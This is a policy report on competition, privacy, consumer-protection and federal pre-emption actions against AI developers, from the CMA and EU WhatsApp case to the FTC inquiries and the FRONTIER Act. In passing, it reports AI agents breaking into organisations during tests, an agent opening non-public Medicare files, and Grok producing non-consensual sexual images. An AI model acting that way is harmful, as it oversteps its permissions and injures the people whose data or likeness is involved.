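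The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harmed competition, and it said that its lack of power to intervene did not mean there were no concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) makes the outcome sound more favourable than it was by calling it a clearance.

The delay probably helped Microsoft, because the CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025, after OpenAI had found new investors and gained the right to use other suppliers. A year earlier, the CMA would have had much less evidence of OpenAI's independence, though it might still have reached the same decision. The larger problem is that a partnership can be too small to investigate when it begins, and the time limit for investigating it can pass before it becomes important.

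TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' view that pressure on regulators to promote economic growth may have influenced the CMA. In January 2025 ministers had replaced its chairman with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The formal inquiry lasted only one day, but this is weak evidence of a rushed decision because the CMA had been gathering evidence since December 2023. The January change to the computing contract is enough to explain the CMA's decision to clear the deal.

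### Google's stake in Anthropic

The US Justice Department came closer to breaking up a partnership in its search monopoly case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November the department proposed remedies that included requiring Google to sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies. The department feared that Google would use its money to control the chatbots that might replace search.

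Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Anthropic told the court that forcing Google to sell the stake would lower Anthropic's value and help its larger rivals. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, the US Justice Department dropped its demand for a sale, saying that banning such investments might have "unintended consequences". It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

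The decision not to require a sale of Google's stake was probably right for competition. A sale would have punished Google by taking money and computing power from one of its competitors, and the stake carried few formal rights. Mehta's September 2025 ruling addressed AI more directly. He refused to order the sale of Chrome but barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, so that it could not repeat with chatbots what it had done in search. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

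### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

AI developers need access to customers as well as computing power. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and several smaller assistants were previously available in WhatsApp through a service that Meta sells to businesses. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the service's terms to exclude any company whose main offering there was an AI assistant, though other businesses, such as shops, could still use AI to answer their customers. According to Help Net Security's *EU targets Meta over WhatsApp AI access restrictions* (2026), Meta's own assistant was the only one left on the app from 15 January 2026.

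Italy began investigating Meta in July 2025 over the way the company built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy. The European Commission opened a case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. GDN Online reports that the complaints came from the developer of the Poke.com assistant, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival.

In March 2026 Meta let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee would keep them out as effectively as the ban had. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* notes that this was the second time the Commission had used its current power to issue temporary orders, after a case against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The order lasts until June 2029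 or the end of the case, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for ignoring it, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

To obtain such an order, the Commission had to show that Meta had probably broken the law and that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains why Meta's earlier openness counted against it. A dominant company can usually refuse to share a service unless competitors cannot do without it. That test is easier to meet when the company has already granted access and then withdraws it.

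Meta argues that people can find chatbots in app stores and on websites, and that European businesses that pay to use WhatsApp would be subsidising OpenAI and other giants. The first argument has some merit, since ChatGPT became hugely popular without WhatsApp. A small developer such as Agentik has more need of WhatsApp, because few people will install an assistant they have never heard of. The subsidy argument is reasonable for OpenAI, but a fee that OpenAI could afford might still exclude start-ups.

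ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in July, according to t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. In October the Commission published its full decision, which rejected Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the ban (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Turkey has also issued a temporary order and opened a full investigation (Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*).

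### Did the partnerships help competition?

There is a good argument that the partnerships helped competition. Without Amazon and Google, Anthropic might not have been able to train models that compete with OpenAI's or with Google's own. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted that partnerships can give developers scarce resources and help them bring models to market faster. Taking money from two rival cloud companies also gave Anthropic more freedom than a single investor would have allowed.

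The partnerships' benefit is less clear for AI developers that never found a large technology company as a partner, because they had to compete for chips with developers whose investors owned the data centres. The partnerships also brought the largest cloud companies a great deal of guaranteed business. They probably increased competition between frontier models but made it harder for a new cloud company to challenge the existing ones.

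Exclusive ties have since weakened. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the company and ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with new computing power. Days later OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. But circular spending, in which a developer buys services from its own investor, has spread. In November Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

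The inquiries contributed only a little to the loosening of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while regulators were examining the partnership, and press reports linked the two. But OpenAI needed more computing power than one supplier would provide, which was a stronger reason to end exclusivity than a British inquiry. The WhatsApp case had a quicker effect because the Commission could identify a specific ban and reverse it without measuring how much influence one company had over another.

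### Can developers agree to slow down?

Competition law also limits what rival developers can do together for safety. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Developers that warn one another about a new jailbreak run little legal risk. An agreement to delay new models or cap training compute would be much harder to defend, because it resembles a limit on output.

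Developers would probably not help their case by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The argument that racing between developers makes AI unsafe is very similar.

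Competition authorities have reason to be wary of safety agreements, because companies that meet to set a standard can also agree not to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' work on some common technical standards.

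Neither the FTC's study nor the CMA's merger decisions dealt with agreements between developers on safety or pace. Such agreements became a more pressing issue in September 2026, when the six signatories of the Accord agreed to meet and work out standards among themselves. Ferguson helps lead the Super Intelligence Force as well as the FTC, so his agency may be reluctant to object. His approval would not stop a state or a private company from suing, and a private company that wins can collect three times its losses. Smaller labs might sue if the standards shut them out, and some already complain that closed-door model reviews favour the leaders.

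Developers can cooperate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. They can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act lets officials sponsor agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it this way for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but officials would first have to find a threat to national defence or preparedness. Developers can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, because antitrust law generally exempts joint appeals to the government.

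## Consumer protection and data protection actions

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order came four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and 16 months before the EU's AI Act entered into force.

The Italian authority could act this early because it did not need a new law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act has banned unfair and deceptive business practices since 1938. Neither law mentions AI, so an agency does not have to decide whether a model is powerful enough to be covered. It has to show that a company mishandled personal data, misled its customers or injured them unfairly.

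### Italy takes ChatGPT offline

The case began with a bug that, on 20 March 2023, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press, according to its later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It issued the emergency order ten days after the bug. The order covered personal data and not the chatbot itself, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked access there.

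On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met several conditions. Chiara (2025) lists a published privacy policy first. OpenAI also had to do the following:

- let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- let people correct false information about themselves or have it deleted
- find a legal basis for training other than its contract with users
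- ask users their age, and plan a stronger check
- run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age verification system. "Verification" is a generous term, because users only confirmed their own age and a child could lie. The other two were real changes to a product that people used worldwide.

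### The fine and the court in Rome

The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, decided on 2 November. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and had told users too little about what it did with their data. It also objected that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had no proper age checks and had not run the media campaign. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign.

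OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. Cross-Border Data Forum considers the breaches hard to dispute but also questions the amount, which was close to the €20 million Italy fined Clearview AI for mass facial recognition.

OpenAI has not had to pay the fine imposed by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judgment concerns only which country's authority had the power to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose only EU base is in one country answers mainly to that country's authority when its processing affects people in several. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised its Dublin subsidiary as its EU base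 on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, and held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

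The judge's rule is easy to apply because it avoids the question of whether a breach was complete, which can take a trial of its own to settle. It also lets a developer launch in Europe without a base there, then choose its regulator while others are investigating. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, calls the result an enforcement gap and finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive. In theory, Ireland takes over the case and the developer still faces enforcement. However, Cross-Border Data Forum found in March 2026 that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations.

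After the ruling, any national authority can still use the emergency power to take urgent measures for up to three months, so Italy could repeat what it did in 2023.

### Pressure from Ireland

Google, Meta, X and OpenAI all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's data protection regulator is the most important one in Europe for AI. So far it has changed AI training mainly through negotiation. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

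In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's Grok. Within about a month, X agreed to stop using the disputed posts permanently.

A newer case concerns people who are not users. In November 2026, The Insider, a Russian-language outlet relaying an interview in Politico, reported that X had begun in late October to train models on "third-party data" collected by an AI agent called Grok Bot. If someone sends holiday photos to a friend who uses the agent, the people in the photos are third parties. X suspended the training after a few weeks of complaints from the regulator. Such problems will probably grow as agents read more of their users' messages, because people without an account cannot use an opt-out in the settings.

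### DeepSeek and the difference between privacy and security

Two data protection authorities acted against DeepSeek's chatbot within a month of the release of R1. Italy's authority, the Garante, asked the company what data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in place in March 2026.

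South Korea's privacy regulator took a softer approach and achieved more. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads on 15 February. The regulator then found that the app had sent users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, without consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, revised its privacy policy and returned to Korean app stores on 28 April.

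National security was a separate ground for restricting DeepSeek. In early February 2025, South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked it on their own computers, fearing that sensitive information would end up in China. A ministry can impose such a ban without showing that DeepSeek broke any law, but the ban protects only the ministry, whereas a privacy order requires a breach and protects every user. The same evidence can prompt both kinds of action, since privacy regulators and intelligence agencies both worry about prompts being transferred to China.

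Neither kind of measure applied to the model weights, so an Italian company could still download R1 and run it on its own computers without sending data to China.

In June 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority also opened a case against DeepSeek for not clearly warning users that its chatbot might invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. The result was modest, but it shows that a consumer agency can address a model's unreliability without any law on AI.

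### The FTC's inquiries

In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a first demand for documents about the March bug and about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. More than three years later, the inquiry has led to no public finding or lawsuit.

In September 2025 the FTC began a study, like its partnership inquiry, of chatbots that act as friends or companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested the chatbots' effects on children, enforced age limits and made money from users' attention. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month, and Character.AI soon barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The FTC's orders were only part of the reason for these changes. Parents had already sued both companies over the deaths of teenagers, and OpenAI had announced its controls nine days before the orders.

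The third inquiry concerns the behaviour of the models themselves. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry, and *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry the same day. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands of more than 50 pages each. According to Axios, they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to question senior executives and send demands to outside AI organisations. This kind of demand requires testimony to the FTC's own investigators, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the testimony would be before Congress.

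### Why a consumer agency can examine model safety

The request for marketing materials points to a deception case, in which the FTC would compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their own documents show. The second theory, unfairness, does not require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
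2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal the payment details of more than 619,000 guests. A developer that tests hacking agents in a badly sealed environment is arguably careless in a similar way.

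The comparison is limited because Wyndham's guests were consumers who lost data, while the agents in the summer's incidents mostly broke into organisations. The FTC would have to show that the break-ins injured ordinary people, or were likely to. It would also need to order specific measures, such as cutting test environments off from the internet. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order telling a medical laboratory, LabMD, to keep its security "reasonable", because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to make models reasonably safe would invite the same objection.

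Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has also narrowed the kind of case he is likely to bring. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Ferguson had opposed that case from the start, arguing that a general tool is not illegal just because someone might misuse it. But he has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their own test instructions lead an agent to hack someone, according to The News International. On that view, the Hugging Face attack is a better target for enforcement than a chatbot that could help a criminal.

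By early December, no FTC complaint against OpenAI or Anthropic had become public. But eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its demands, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about how safe ChatGPT was.

### Sexual deepfakes made with Grok

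In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the same number as an estimate based on a sample, so "at least" is too confident, though the scale was clearly very large.

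Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. Neither had reached a decision by early December. In its October update, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. It would still have to publish a provisional view and hear X's reply.

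xAI had changed Grok well before that, blocking images of real people in revealing clothes within days of the British investigation opening. However, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters could still obtain sexualised images, even after telling Grok that the subjects had not consented. xAI later stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with Grok and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them. Ofcom also found that X was showing pornography to accounts that had not proved their age, which X has since corrected.

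Ofcom obtained some of these changes without clear legal power. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. Grok's account on X is part of such a service, but users of the separate Grok app can make images that nobody else sees. Ofcom said in January that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app.

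The European case similarly depends on whether X's duties cover Grok. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services each year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. That seems right for the version built into X. If the Commission accepted the omission, a platform could avoid the duty by leaving its riskiest feature out of the report.

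### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited selling, deploying or using AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material (text quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That percentage is more than double the one for breaching the duties on general-purpose models.

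A general image generator like Grok can produce nudified images even if its developer didn't intend it. According to Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, a provider needs adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before it can put a system on the market. It is hard to define what is adequate, since determined users get round most safeguards. The European Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

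The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says national authorities and the AI Office will enforce the ban, and victims can go directly to court. The Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding these apps. This request is probably the most useful step for now, because small operators outside Europe may ignore a fine but still need customers to find them. A day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU.

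Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. The criticism is fair for X. But the DSA regulates platforms and search engines, which do not include websites that charge users to create fake nude images of people.

### Medicare files in Australia

In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files. The delay in notification became a separate issue, and both the government and parliament responded to the incident.

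Australia's Privacy Act does not fit such a case well. An organisation that holds personal information must tell the regulator and the people affected about a breach that is likely to cause them serious harm. It has 30 days to assess a suspected breach and must then notify them as soon as practicable. This duty falls on the organisation whose files were opened, although the developer has the agent's logs and could give the earliest warning. The Ada Lovelace Institute feared the same problem in Britain's plans.

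If its agent copied personal information, OpenAI might have broken a different rule, which requires companies to collect such information lawfully and fairly. That could lead to a penalty much later, but a duty on developers to warn the victim within a day or two would do more for the people whose information was in the files.

### Which actions changed a product

| Action | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|
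| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age question | 29 days |
| Italy's fine on OpenAI, 2024 | None from the fine, which a court annulled | None |
| South Korea's case on DeepSeek, 2025 | No more unauthorised transfers, new privacy policy | 72 days from the suspension |
| Ofcom's investigation of X, 2026 | Limits on sexual images in Grok | Days for the first limits, months for others |
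| Irish complaints about Grok Bot, 2026 | Pause in training on third-party data | A few weeks |
| FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | None known by early December | None |

Regulators got quick results when they could threaten to close a market or stop a particular use of data, and when the developer could fix the problem cheaply. A privacy notice, for example, costs OpenAI almost nothing. In the Grok case, public anger contributed to the result alongside Ofcom's action. Formal decisions took years or never came, and this matters because other developers learn what the law requires from those decisions rather than from private negotiations.

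Consumer and data protection laws mostly don't cover frontier risks. A model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus without processing personal data or deceiving its user. The theft of model weights harms the developer first. None of these laws requires a developer to test for such dangers before release, and a regulator that acts on complaints will receive very few about a model that only the developer's staff can use.

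## US federal action against state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws specifically for frontier developers. Congress has not, so the state laws are the main source of binding safety duties for these companies in the United States. Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws through a moratorium, an executive order and lawsuits. By early December 2026 they had not overturned any of the three frontier laws.

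### What the three laws require

The laws share a basic design that requires developers to publish a plan for finding and controlling catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists transparency reports and whistleblower protections among the laws' common features.

| Law | Threshold | Main duty | Penalty | Start date |
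|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
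| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California's | Safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | Civil penalties | Legislature passed it in May 2026 |

These fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer just above the $500 million threshold would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation in California. In November 2026 New York lawmakers proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0" with daily fines. A repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, whatever their revenue, and would make them pay for a yearly safety audit.

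### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

Congress can pre-empt a state law by saying so in a statute. A federal statute can also pre-empt a state law by implication, if a company could not obey both or if the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Implied pre-emption is of little use against SB 53, because Congress has passed no frontier safety law that SB 53 could conflict with.

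A president has a much weaker claim to override state law when acting without Congress. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, because neither a treaty nor a statute gave him the power to impose it. Trump's order on state AI laws also lacks a treaty or statute that would let it override those laws.

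The Justice Department can still argue in court that a state law violates the Constitution. It could claim that the law places too great a burden on trade between states, but the Supreme Court made that claim harder to win in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. California can make a similar argument about a model that a company trains in Texas and sells in San Francisco. A free-speech challenge might have a better chance, since the frontier laws require companies to publish information.

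### The moratorium and the defence bill

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. His proposal, part of a large budget bill, would have withheld federal money from states that enforced such laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from the bill.

Opposition to the measure was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing it, was also open to some forms of pre-emption. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a bill she was leading by March 2026 that would override state laws but add federal protections for children and artists.

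Supporters of pre-emption next tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. That failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### What the December 2025 order achieved

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered "onerous". States with such laws would lose access to the money left over from a $42.5 billion broadband programme after they had paid for building networks.

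The list changes no law, although it could guide lawsuits and funding decisions. The funding condition is a more serious threat to poorer states. But Congress set the terms of the broadband programme in 2021 without mentioning AI, so a state that lost money could argue that officials had invented the condition. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

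On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, and courts are free to disagree. The theory also fits the frontier laws badly, because the FTC Act bans deception and a developer can publish a safety plan without deceiving anyone.

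The Justice Department's best-known case concerned Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. xAI sued in April 2026, and the department joined the case later that month. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by exempting some uses of AI meant to increase diversity, a claim that did not depend on Trump's order.

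Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but the legislature had already postponed the original law once, and Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts when he signed it. Because there was no ruling, the administration gained no precedent to use against other states' laws.

The White House had a clearer success in Utah, where it relied on political pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a frontier AI law with the same 10^26 threshold as California's. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. A similar letter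 would have achieved little in California. Even in Utah the effect may not last, because Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Congress could settle the matter by passing its own law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and pay for outside audits every six months. CAISI would get $300 million over three years, about ten times its current yearly budget.

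In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Reports disagreed about whether the draft would override existing state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could. The office of Trahan, one of the draft's two authors, said it would "federalize" those laws.

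Two software industry groups supported the draft, but unions and consumer groups opposed it. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

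### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the frontier safety part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds duties as a developer grows:

1. **Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations** publishes a report on each new model and tells the government about critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control.
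2. **A large developer** also publishes and follows a safety framework and hires an independent auditor every year. It qualifies if, over three years, it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development.
3. **A very large developer** must also let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety continuously. The limits here are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

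These limits cover companies with modest revenue but very high spending, which California's $500 million revenue test would miss. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, adds that the bill shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days in the draft to 72 hours.

A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and license the assessors, who would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This test is more demanding than checking whether a company followed its own plan, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such an incident. Two honest assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

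The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. The developer could demand a hearing and later go to court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed one could face ten years in prison.

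This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic would have been harder to defend, though the department could have claimed to be acting against a lesser danger.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The ban is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date, whereas the June draft had a three-year limit. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia attacked a three-year limit, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection would apply even more strongly to a permanent ban.

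*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the sponsors meant it to cover existing laws. A court might still read "new" as exempting them.

On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month.

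### The Senate bills

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a different bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could make developers prove they were taking reasonable precautions, though it was unclear what would count as reasonable.

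Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). Its penalties would reach $250,000 a day, a quarter of the ordinary maximum in the FRONTIER Act. Schatz earlier led a bill to repeal Trump's December order, so he is unlikely to favour overriding strong state laws.

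| Proposal | Agency | Main duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft | CAISI | Safety framework, incident reports, audits every six months | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | New under secretary of commerce | Safety framework, yearly audits, incident reports, continuous assessment of the largest developers | Blocks state duties in three areas, with no expiry |
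| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Commerce Department | The same, with wider incident reports and audits of AI that helps build AI | Displaces only weaker laws |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | Commerce secretary | Reasonable precautions, with government testing | Blocks state laws on some model risks |

### One national rule or many state rules?

Supporters of pre-emption say a company cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumed and no independent study has confirmed.

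The group's head, Matt Schruers, worries most about small businesses. His concern is reasonable for AI laws in general, but the heaviest duties in the frontier laws apply to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Those laws are also similar enough for a company to use much of the same paperwork in all three states. The White House adds that state laws must not get in the way of American dominance in AI, but publishing a safety plan seems unlikely to make OpenAI lose its lead over DeepSeek.

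A better argument for federal rules is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state, and California has neither the NSA's intelligence nor a testing centre like CAISI. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

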